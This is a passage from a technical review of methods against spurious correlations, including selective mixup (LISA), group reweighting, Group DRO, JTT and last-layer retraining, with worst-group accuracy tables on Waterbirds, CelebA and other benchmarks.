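LISA's slope contains the right difference, but it also contains the term *a*δδ<sup>⊤</sup>, the extra variance from having two attribute values in the data. It equals the invariant slope only when δ<sup>⊤</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>Δ = 0, which means roughly that the attribute shifts the inputs in a direction unrelated to the class. Otherwise it only comes closer to the invariant slope. With Beta(2, 2), *a* is 1/12 under the same-label rule and 5/12 under the same-attribute rule.

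The same formulas also cover plain ERM on balanced data, which the theorem doesn't compare with LISA. If all four groups are equally large, Δ̃ equals Δ and *a*<sub>0</sub> equals 1/4, so ERM's slope has the same form as LISA's, with a constant between those of the two rules. In this model, with enough data, balancing the groups would do about as well as LISA.

The theorem's conditions also cover fewer cases than they appear to. With Beta(2, 2), the left side of the second condition is 1.2, so the groups must overlap heavily. If Δ and Δ̃ are equally long, even the ideal classifier is right at most about 65% of the time, and birds are much easier to tell apart than that. The first condition excludes the simplest shortcut problem, in which core and shortcut are separate features with independent noise. There ξ equals ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖, so the condition fails by *C*α. LISA still beats ERM in that case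 because its slope equals the invariant one, but this follows from the slope formula, not the theorem.

The shared class difference is a substantial assumption too. It requires waterbirds to differ from landbirds in the same way on land as on water, which is plausible for birds pasted onto backgrounds but less so for blond hair on women and men. Finally, the result concerns linear regression. Even if only the last layer were trained, the sampling error would be large on Waterbirds, because a ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to that layer and the smallest group has 56 pictures. Yao and colleagues prove a second theorem, with similar conditions, for test data with an attribute value missing from training.

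### Results on the worst group

The experiments compare LISA with ERM, with methods that protect small groups, and with other ways of choosing pairs. All methods use a ResNet-50 for images and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for comments. The numbers are worst-group accuracies averaged over three runs. Upweighting makes examples from small groups count more, and Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. In-group mixup blends only examples that share both label and attribute.

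| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 68.6% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| In-group mixup | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| In-group mixup + upweighting | 71.6% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| Random mixup + upweighting | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

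LISA has the best score on three of the four datasets and is second to Group DRO on Waterbirds. Its 73.3% on Colored MNIST is close to the maximum of about 75% possible with the flipped labels. The improvement comes with a drop in average accuracy relative to ERM of 5.2 points on Waterbirds, 2.5 on CelebA and 3.0 on CivilComments.

Yao and colleagues conclude that LISA's gains come from cancelling the spurious correlation through selective pairing, not just from adding interpolated data. The in-group control supports part of this conclusion. It produces as many new examples as LISA but blends only within groups, and without upweighting it performs far worse than LISA on the three image datasets.

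LISA lost its advantage when the groups were balanced and there was no shortcut to cancel. It scored 0.5 points below ERM on Colored MNIST, 1.0 below on Waterbirds and 1.1 above on CelebA, and ordinary mixup beat it on all three. This also suggests that LISA's gains come from cancelling shortcuts rather than from being a better general-purpose augmentation.

LISA beats ERM by 17 to 73 points, but it beats the best of the upweighted controls by only 1.5 points on Colored MNIST, 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. The Waterbirds margin is smaller than the standard deviation of upweighting across runs (1.3 points). Most of the improvement over ERM therefore doesn't require selective pairs. LISA drew its batches equally from all groups, so the balance of the data probably accounts for much of that improvement, though no control here trains on LISA's pairs without blending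 them.

### Invariance and unfamiliar backgrounds

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the trained networks had become less sensitive to the attribute. They fitted a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the network's raw output scores. They also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to compare the distributions of these scores between examples with the same label but different attribute values.

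| Network | Attribute predicted, Colored MNIST | Attribute predicted, Waterbirds | Divergence, Colored MNIST | Divergence, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.9% | 95.0% | 6.29 | 1.89 |
| Random mixup | 92.3% | 94.5% | 4.74 | 2.91 |
| LISA | 58.4% | 90.3% | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The drop in predictability on Waterbirds looks small, but where birds and backgrounds are correlated, even a network that used only the bird would still contain some information about the background. The divergence avoids this problem by comparing only examples with the same label. By that measure, LISA reduced the dependence on background by more than 90%, while random mixup increased it.

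Other measures give similar results, including one on the network's internal features. However, the comparison covers ERM, random mixup and three penalty methods, but not upweighting or Group DRO. A network trained on balanced groups might have become just as invariant.

Another set of experiments uses only the same-label rule and covers five datasets whose test backgrounds are missing from training. LISA had the best score on each, with gains over ERM ranging from 0.9 points on Amazon reviews to 6.8 on Camelyon17, a set of tissue scans from several hospitals. The Camelyon17 gain is about as large as the standard deviation across runs.

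On three of these datasets, including Camelyon17, Yao and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the attribute and pairing any two examples with the same label. The attribute and the label are only weakly linked in those three datasets, so breaking a known shortcut can't be the main reason this pairing works.

They also used MetaShift to vary how much the test pictures differ from the training pictures. In this version, unlike the indoor–outdoor one described earlier, the training cats are on sofas and beds, and all test animals are on shelves. The training dogs come from four sets of scenes, ranging from cabinets and beds to scenes with surfboards. Each set has a score for its distance from the test scenes.

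| Distance | ERM | Group DRO | LISA | LISA's lead over the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 80.1% | 77.0% | 81.3% | 1.2 points |
| 0.71 | 68.4% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 0.8 points |
| 1.12 | 52.1% | 51.9% | 54.2% | 1.9 points |
| 1.43 | 33.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 3.3 points |

The lead grows at the larger distances, and Yao and colleagues suggest that removing background information matters more there. The mechanism must differ from the one in the two-number example, because no training cat appears next to a surfboard. The same-label rule can blend a cat on a sofa with a cat on a bed, but none of its blends contradicts the link between surfboards and dogs. Perhaps the blending made each class's background less consistent and so less useful as a cue. At 37.5%, the classifier's accuracy on its worst group is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

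Yao and colleagues note that LISA is hard to apply where examples with the same label are difficult to find, as in object detection or generative modelling. They also acknowledge having no theory for the version that ignores the attribute, which worked on three datasets. The need for attribute labels is arguably a greater limit in practice, and later methods such as SelecMix are designed to find useful pairs without them.

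### Later uses with known attributes

Jo and colleagues (2026) still describe LISA as a common baseline when the attributes are known. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 75.6% for LISA and 74.5% for Group DRO on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays.

The same-label rule has also been used in computerised adaptive testing, where each question is picked according to the examinee's answers so far. In *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a trained question picker exaggerates existing patterns by giving easier questions to examinees who mostly answer correctly and harder ones to those who mostly don't. Their label is whether an answer is correct, and the attribute is the examinee's overall share of correct answers, in three bands (up to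 40%, 40–60% and above 60%). The bias-conflicting examples are correct answers from the lowest band and wrong answers from the highest.

Tian and colleagues' method matches each examinee in an outer band with the one in the balanced middle band whose estimated skills are most similar. It then takes one question from each, answered the same way, and blends the questions' numerical features, such as difficulty. LISA instead picks a random partner from the opposite extreme. Tian and colleagues do not cite LISA.

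They tested it on two datasets with four combinations of models, after five and after ten questions, using test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with reweighting in 15 of the 16 comparisons, typically by about 2 points. Blending across bands also worked better than blending within one band or within one examinee's answers, which matches the result of LISA's in-group control. But worst-group accuracy was still below 50% in 13 of the 16 cases.

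Two studies reran LISA on text. One of them, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025), trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words misleadingly suggest that one follows from the other. ERM scored 62.4%, random mixup 69.3% and LISA 72.2%. On the rare groups of CivilComments, the scores were 63.5%, 66.9% and 70.7%, in the same order. LISA's gain over ERM there is less than half of what Yao and colleagues found, mostly because the ERM baseline is 7.5 points higher than theirs.

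Korakakis and colleagues' method outperformed LISA by 3.4 points on HANS and 3.2 on CivilComments. Like LISA, it blends examples with the same label, but it mixes up to half of a rare example into each common one and leaves the rare examples unchanged. When they reversed the direction, accuracy rose on common examples and fell on rare ones. LISA blends in both directions, so it may dilute some of the rare features that the network needs to learn. The two methods also find their groups differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blending direction.

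In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result for LISA. They studied text from two sources, such as two hospitals. The label was about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and they reversed the imbalance for testing. They tuned every method with 16 random searches per dataset and ran it with five random seeds.

| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Mean |
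|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Random mixup | 84% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| Drawing rare groups more often | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding examples from common groups | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

LISA had higher worst-group accuracy than every other method except the two that simply balance the groups. On three other datasets, where the attribute was sex, race or genre, it did about as well as discarding examples. Tan and colleagues attribute LISA's advantage over the more complex methods to its balanced sampling. They didn't test this separately, but blending brought no visible benefit beyond that of balanced data in these experiments.

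## Reweighting, resampling and last-layer retraining

LISA both balances the groups and blends images, and in some comparisons balancing alone did as well as the full method. The methods in this section leave the inputs unchanged. Most of them change how much each training example counts, while one retrains only the last layer of an already trained network.

### Group weights

To stop the large groups from dominating the average loss, multiply the loss of every example in group *g* by a weight *w<sub>g</sub>*. If *n<sub>g</sub>* is the size of the group and *L<sub>g</sub>* its average loss, the objective becomes

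$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g w_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

With *K* groups, each should have a coefficient of 1/*K*. Setting *n<sub>g</sub>w<sub>g</sub>*/*n* = 1/*K* gives

$$w_g=\frac{n}{K\,n_g}$$

For Waterbirds, the weights are:

| Group | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 4,795 / (4 × 3,498) | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 4,795 / (4 × 184) | 6.5 |
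| Waterbirds on land | 4,795 / (4 × 56) | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 4,795 / (4 × 1,057) | 1.1 |

One waterbird on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) leave out the factor *K*, which only changes the scale of the loss.

The weights also switch ERM from the shortcut to the core in the noisy two-number example. Weights of 0.53 on the 950 bias-aligned examples and 10 on the 50 bias-conflicting ones lower the shortcut's accuracy from 95% to 50% and leave the core's at 90%.

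There are three ways to achieve this balance. Weighting the loss keeps the natural mix of examples in each batch but multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its group. Resampling picks a group uniformly at random, then picks an example from it. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest.

Weighting and resampling have the same expected gradient, but weighting is noisier. A batch of 128 Waterbirds pictures drawn at natural frequency contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about 22% of batches contain none. A resampled batch contains 32 on average. The "upweighting" baseline in the 2019 study by Sagawa and colleagues is resampling, which they chose because an earlier study had found it more effective. Subsampling Waterbirds keeps 224 pictures, less than 5% of the training set.

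### Group DRO

Inverse-frequency weights correct for the size of a group but not for its difficulty. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\,\max_{q}\,\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

The group weights *q<sub>g</sub>* are non-negative and add up to one. An earlier algorithm jumped to the worst group at every step, which made training unstable. Group DRO shifts the weights gradually instead:

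1. Draw a group at random, and an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η<sub>q</sub>ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η<sub>q</sub> is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's weight.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on each of the other three groups, the step size is 0.1, and all four groups start with equal weights. If the losses stay the same, ten updates per group raise the weight of waterbirds on land from 25% to 69%. Once the network does better on them than on the other groups, their weight shrinks again.

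Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than resampling, by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 points on CelebA. The difference was much larger on MultiNLI, where resampling scored 64.8%, ERM 66.4% and Group DRO 77.7%. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) suggest this is because only about 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain a negation word, so a model has to learn other features anyway. In their explanation, balancing removes this mild shortcut completely but makes the model fit the rest of the data less well, while Group DRO can make a smaller correction.

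Fixed weights can't always reproduce Group DRO's solution. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, but finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they give a counterexample with two data points. A compromise setting of the model has a worst loss of 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a setting that fits one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

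Group DRO also tolerates some error in the group labels. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, making 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Why weights can lose their effect

All of this assumes that the network can't fit every training example. If it can, the loss is close to zero in every group, and it makes little difference which group counts most. The 2019 results show how much Group DRO depends on preventing such a fit, either with a strong penalty on large network weights (an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty) or by stopping early. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM and then Group DRO:

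| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Stopped early | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the two image datasets. A network that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and errors in the small groups add least to the average loss that ERM minimises, whereas Group DRO penalises those errors heavily.

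The logistic loss never reaches exactly zero, so one might expect the weights to keep some influence. A short calculation shows why it fades. Let *m* be the margin of an example, meaning the model's score in favour of the right label. For a large margin the logistic loss is about e<sup>−m</sup>, so a weighted loss is

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 21.4 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 21.4, or about 3.1. When a linear model can separate the training data, gradient descent without regularisation increases the margins without limit, so a fixed shift of 3.1 matters less and less. The direction of the solution approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary and is the same for any positive weights. An ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty or early stopping keeps the margins small enough for the shift to matter.

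Deep networks behave similarly. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights strongly affect the model early in training, but that for most ratios between 256:1 and 1:256 the result eventually becomes indistinguishable from unweighted training. An ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty restored part of the effect. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the pattern. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern on toy data and CIFAR-10.

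Unlike reweighting, discarding data changes which examples the network has to fit. In the noisy two-number example, a network relying on the core feature had to memorise 100 examples, while one relying on the shortcut had to memorise only 50. Reweighting doesn't change these counts. Subsampling to 25 examples per group leaves 100 examples, of which the core feature gets about 10 wrong and the shortcut still gets 50 wrong. The network's tendency to memorise less should now favour the core feature.

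In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues compared weighted losses with subsampling on CelebA, using ResNet-10 networks of different widths. With weighted losses, the narrowest network reached 74.4% accuracy on the worst group, while the widest networks reached less than 40%. Large networks trained on a subsample containing 3.4% of the original data reached 84.9%, with about the same average accuracy as the narrowest network. Sagawa and colleagues also proved that in a linear model with many noise features, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a weighted model without those features misclassifies less than a quarter. The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, with about 2,000 bias-aligned examples for each bias-conflicting one.

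*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another theoretical argument for discarding data. It proves that balancing the groups this way can lower the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common).

### Finding the rare examples without attribute labels

Group weights and Group DRO need the attribute of every training example. Two well-known methods instead use the mistakes of a biased network to guess which examples conflict with the shortcut.

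Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning from Failure* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They trained networks on digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of cases. Accuracy at naming the digit on an unbiased test set was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after unbiased training. The same correlation did almost no harm when the task was to name the colour. In the harmful case, the loss on bias-aligned examples fell to nearly zero early in training, before the loss on bias-conflicting ones began to fall.

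Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. The first network, *f<sub>B</sub>*, uses a loss that deliberately strengthens its bias, the generalised cross-entropy

$$\text{GCE}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by *p<sup>q</sup>*. At *q* = 0.7, an example that the network already gets right with 90% confidence counts almost five times as much as one at 10%. The network therefore concentrates on easy examples, which tend to be bias-aligned. The second network, *f<sub>D</sub>*, trains with a weight on each example of

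$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If a waterbird in a forest has a loss of 3 under the biased network and 1 under the other, its weight is 0.75. A waterbird on a lake, with losses of 0.05 and 0.2, gets 0.2.

When 99.5% of the coloured digits were bias-aligned, the method raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the attribute labels, reached 59.7%.

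Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaces the parallel networks with two ordinary training runs. The first run stops early, and JTT records the training examples that the network misclassifies. The second run starts afresh on a dataset that contains each of those examples λ<sub>up</sub> times and every other example once. Liu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

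| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (uses attribute labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT's set of errors on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. By the paper's figures, about half of the set were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird, probably because waterbirds are less common than landbirds overall. Removing these pictures lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, while replacing every picture in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work as an approximate form of group and class weighting, and which individual pictures it finds hardly matters.

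JTT and Learning from Failure still need attribute labels on the validation data. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5% for JTT and 44.1% for Learning from Failure, well below the 72.6% of an ERM network tuned for the worst group. JTT doesn't need many labels, though. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many.

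If some examples have labels for the spurious attribute, a method can also train on those labels. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses them to train a network that predicts the attribute, labels the rest of the training set with its predictions, and then runs Group DRO. On CelebA and MultiNLI, this came close to the performance of Group DRO with full labels while using attribute labels for at most 1.5% of the examples.

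*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) introduces GIC, a method that infers the spurious attribute without attribute labels. GIC compares the training set with a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. It searches for a feature that predicts the label well in training but whose correlation with the label differs between the two datasets, because a core feature should have the same correlation in both. GIC identified the groups more accurately than earlier methods, and gave its best results when combined with LISA's way of choosing pairs.

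### How far simple balancing goes

Idrissi and colleagues compared the more elaborate methods with simply balancing either the groups or the classes. Balancing the classes needs no attribute labels for training. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
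|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Subsampling classes | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Resampling classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Resampling groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

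Group DRO's lead over balancing the groups comes almost entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling the groups does about as well as group DRO and takes roughly a seventh of the time per pass. Class balancing without attribute labels beats JTT on average, though not on every dataset.

ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 41.1% for standard training in the 2019 study and 47.8% after some tuning. The wider search for settings probably accounts for much of the difference. Subsampling beats this well-tuned ERM baseline by only about 6 points on CelebA and 4 on Waterbirds, far less than the gains usually reported on these datasets. JTT's advantage over ERM disappears on three of the four datasets.

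This tuning relies on validation data with attribute labels. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 19.7 for JTT and 10.4 for group subsampling. They conclude that attribute labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

The results of Idrissi and colleagues also match the theory of vanishing weights. Without early stopping and strong regularisation, resampling groups lost 12.0 points and Group DRO 10.3, while subsampling groups lost 1.5. The best resampled model on Waterbirds trained for just three passes through the data. The paper notes that resampling so briefly is a mild form of subsampling. By its formula, three passes would show the network only about 64% of the landbirds on land.

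### Retraining the last layer

In a typical image classifier, most layers turn the picture into a list of features, and a final linear layer multiplies those features by weights to get a score for each class. Reliance on a shortcut could come from either part. The earlier layers may never have learned features that identify the bird, or the final layer may give the background too much weight even though those features are present.

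Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities by testing ERM networks on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four training sets:

| Training pictures | Usual test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
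| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bias-conflicting picture recognised the birds almost as well as one trained without backgrounds. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which could have supplied many of the bird features, but similar experiments without pretraining also recovered the core feature in most cases. The main exception was an artificial dataset in which a very simple shortcut always matched the label and the core feature was a small photograph of a car or truck.

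Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, takes advantage of this in three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the features of a small held-out dataset in which all groups are equally large.
3. Fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression, with an ℓ<sub>1</sub> penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

They used part of the validation set as the held-out data, repeated step 3 with ten random balanced subsets, and averaged the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. This roughly matches or beats Group DRO on all but MultiNLI, without using attribute labels on the training set.

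The held-out data gave the method an advantage on Waterbirds. The balanced validation set has about 1,200 pictures, so it should contain more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. The other methods in the comparison used these pictures only for tuning, except Spread Spurious Attribute, which also trained on them and reached 89.0%.

Fresh data also matter because the features of memorised examples can be misleading. Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on the original training data worked significantly worse. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) avoids this problem by splitting the training set, using one part to learn the features and the other to retrain the last layer. This method did better than Group DRO and JTT in the paper's experiments.

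The success of last-layer retraining suggests that ERM fails on these benchmarks mainly because of how it weights its features. Kirichenko and colleagues describe later work that supports this, finding that ERM features are about as good as those from Group DRO. If so, the network can learn what a waterbird looks like without augmentation, and gains from blended images may come largely from a better-balanced last layer.

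Last-layer retraining has limits. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. When texture and shape indicated different classes, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this share to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

### The contrast with augmentation

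Reweighting uses only examples that people have collected and labelled, so it needs no assumption about what label a new input should have. LISA assumes that a 70/30 blend of two bird images should have a 70/30 label, and editing an image's background assumes that the edit leaves the bird intact.

Weighting makes training rely heavily on a few examples. In Waterbirds, 56 pictures account for a quarter of the weighted objective. If losses vary equally within each group, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over about 650 pictures, by the standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². That is more than the 224 pictures left after subsampling, but far fewer than the 4,795 in the full training set.

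Label errors matter more for the same reason. A mislabelled picture among the waterbirds on land counts 21 times as much as it did under ERM. JTT and Learning from Failure also give more weight to examples that are hard for the first network, and mislabelled examples are hard for it too. Nam and colleagues compare the late learning of bias-conflicting examples to the way networks learn random labels.

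The best recent test doesn't show blending helping most when rare examples are very scarce, although we would expect this if blending makes them harder to memorise. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) runs this test on Colored MNIST, comparing methods as the shortcut gets stronger and when one group is missing from training. Its own method, SCER, combines a worst-group loss with a penalty that discourages the last layer from using differences between examples with the same label but different attributes.

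| Method | 80% aligned | 95% aligned | 99% aligned | One group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| Resampling | 72.2% | 70.7% | 45.4% | 16.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 70.7% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 71.4% | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 72.8% | 56.0% | 59.6% |

Up to 95%, the four remedies are within about 2 points of each other. At 99%, LISA does little better than ERM, while resampling and Group DRO keep part of their gains. At this level, resampling and LISA scores vary by 8 to 10 points between runs, but the gap between the two methods is 35 points.

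The same paper also lists Group DRO at 89.0% on CelebA and 76.0% on MultiNLI, close to the 88.9% and 77.7% reported in 2019. Its Waterbirds figure, taken from an earlier benchmark, is 78.6%, compared with 91.4% in 2019 and 87.1% in the runs of Idrissi and colleagues. The Waterbirds result clearly depends on the set-up, perhaps because Group DRO needs careful regularisation when the smallest group has only 56 pictures.

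If a group has no training examples, its weight *n*/(*K n<sub>g</sub>*) is undefined and there are no examples to resample. SCER can still help because it infers the attribute's effect from the groups that are present. Editing image backgrounds could in principle create examples of the missing group.

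## Does selective mixup work by blending or by resampling?

The way LISA selects pairs also changes how often the network trains on each group, so its gains could come from blending the images or from the new group proportions. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2024) tested this by keeping the selected pairs without blending them.

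This version, called selective sampling, picks a partner for each training example by the same rule as selective mixup. It puts both examples into the batch unchanged, then drops half of the batch at random to keep its usual size. If selective sampling beats ERM, the gain must come from which examples the network was trained on. If selective mixup beats selective sampling under the same rule, blending also helps.

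Teney and colleagues tested selective mixup on five datasets, mostly with nine random seeds, using different combinations of "same" and "different" class and attribute to choose which examples to mix. They compared these with ERM, random mixup and ordinary resampling by class, attribute or group. They reran every baseline in their own code because earlier papers had reported quite different numbers for supposedly identical methods.

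### The resampling hidden in the pairs

The effect on Waterbirds can be calculated from the group counts. LISA's same-attribute rule pairs pictures that have the same background but different classes. The first picture of each pair is drawn at the data's natural frequencies, so 73.0% of first pictures are landbirds on land, and each of these needs a waterbird on land as its partner. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of first pictures but 73.0% of partners, which averages to 37.1% of all pictures drawn. The same calculation gives 37.1% for landbirds on land and 12.9% for each of the two groups with water backgrounds.

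In general, let *p<sub>y,a</sub>* be a group's share of the data, with two classes *y* and two attribute values *a*. The share of the draws is

$$q_{y,a}=\tfrac12\big(p_{y,a}+p_{1-y,a}\big)\ \text{(same attribute)},\qquad q_{y,a}=\tfrac12\big(p_{y,a}+p_{y,1-a}\big)\ \text{(same class)}$$

where the second formula is for LISA's same-label rule, which also requires different attributes. For Waterbirds this gives:

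| Rule for the partner | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds among land / water pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM, random mixup) | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 1.6% / 85.2% |
| Different class, any background | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% / 95.0% |
| Same background, different class | 37.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 12.9% | 50% / 50% |
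| Same class, different background | 38.4% | 38.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 23.2% / 23.2% |
| Group balancing, for comparison | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% / 50% |

Either of LISA's rules stops the background from predicting the class, even before any blending. The same-background rule also balances the classes, while the same-class rule leaves landbirds more than three times as common as waterbirds. A rule that only requires paired images to differ in class balances the classes, but the background still predicts the class. Teney and colleagues measured shares within 1.5 percentage points of these in their own runs.

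These figures describe LISA's published algorithm, not Yao and colleagues' own runs on shortcut datasets, which drew equally from all groups.

The drawback of this hidden balancing is that it repeats a few pictures many times. In one pass of 4,795 unblended pictures, the same-background rule shows each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 32 times, compared with 21 times under group balancing and 10 under the same-class rule. A large network could memorise pictures it sees that often. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) gives this kind of overfitting as a reason not to repeat a small group too much. It proposes balancing classes by partly trimming the larger class and partly repeating the smaller one. On Waterbirds, this method had the best worst-group accuracy (81.1%) of the balancing methods compared.

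This leaves blending a possible role as a regulariser, because it makes each repetition look different.

### Why choosing a different class evens out the classes

Teney and colleagues prove a general result about the "different class" rule. Let **p** be the list of class shares in the data and **p̃** the list of class shares among the partners. Theorem 3.1 states that

$$H(\mathbf p)\le H\!\left(\tfrac12(\mathbf p+\tilde{\mathbf p})\right),\qquad H(\mathbf p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

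The entropy *H* is highest when all classes are equally common, so the theorem means that the rule never makes the classes less even.

With two classes the proof takes one line. If a share *p* of first examples belongs to class 1, every other first example needs a partner from class 1, so class 1 makes up 1 − *p* of the partners. Its share of all draws is

$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=\frac12$$

whatever *p* was, and entropy is at its maximum there. In Waterbirds, waterbirds go from 23.2% to 50%.

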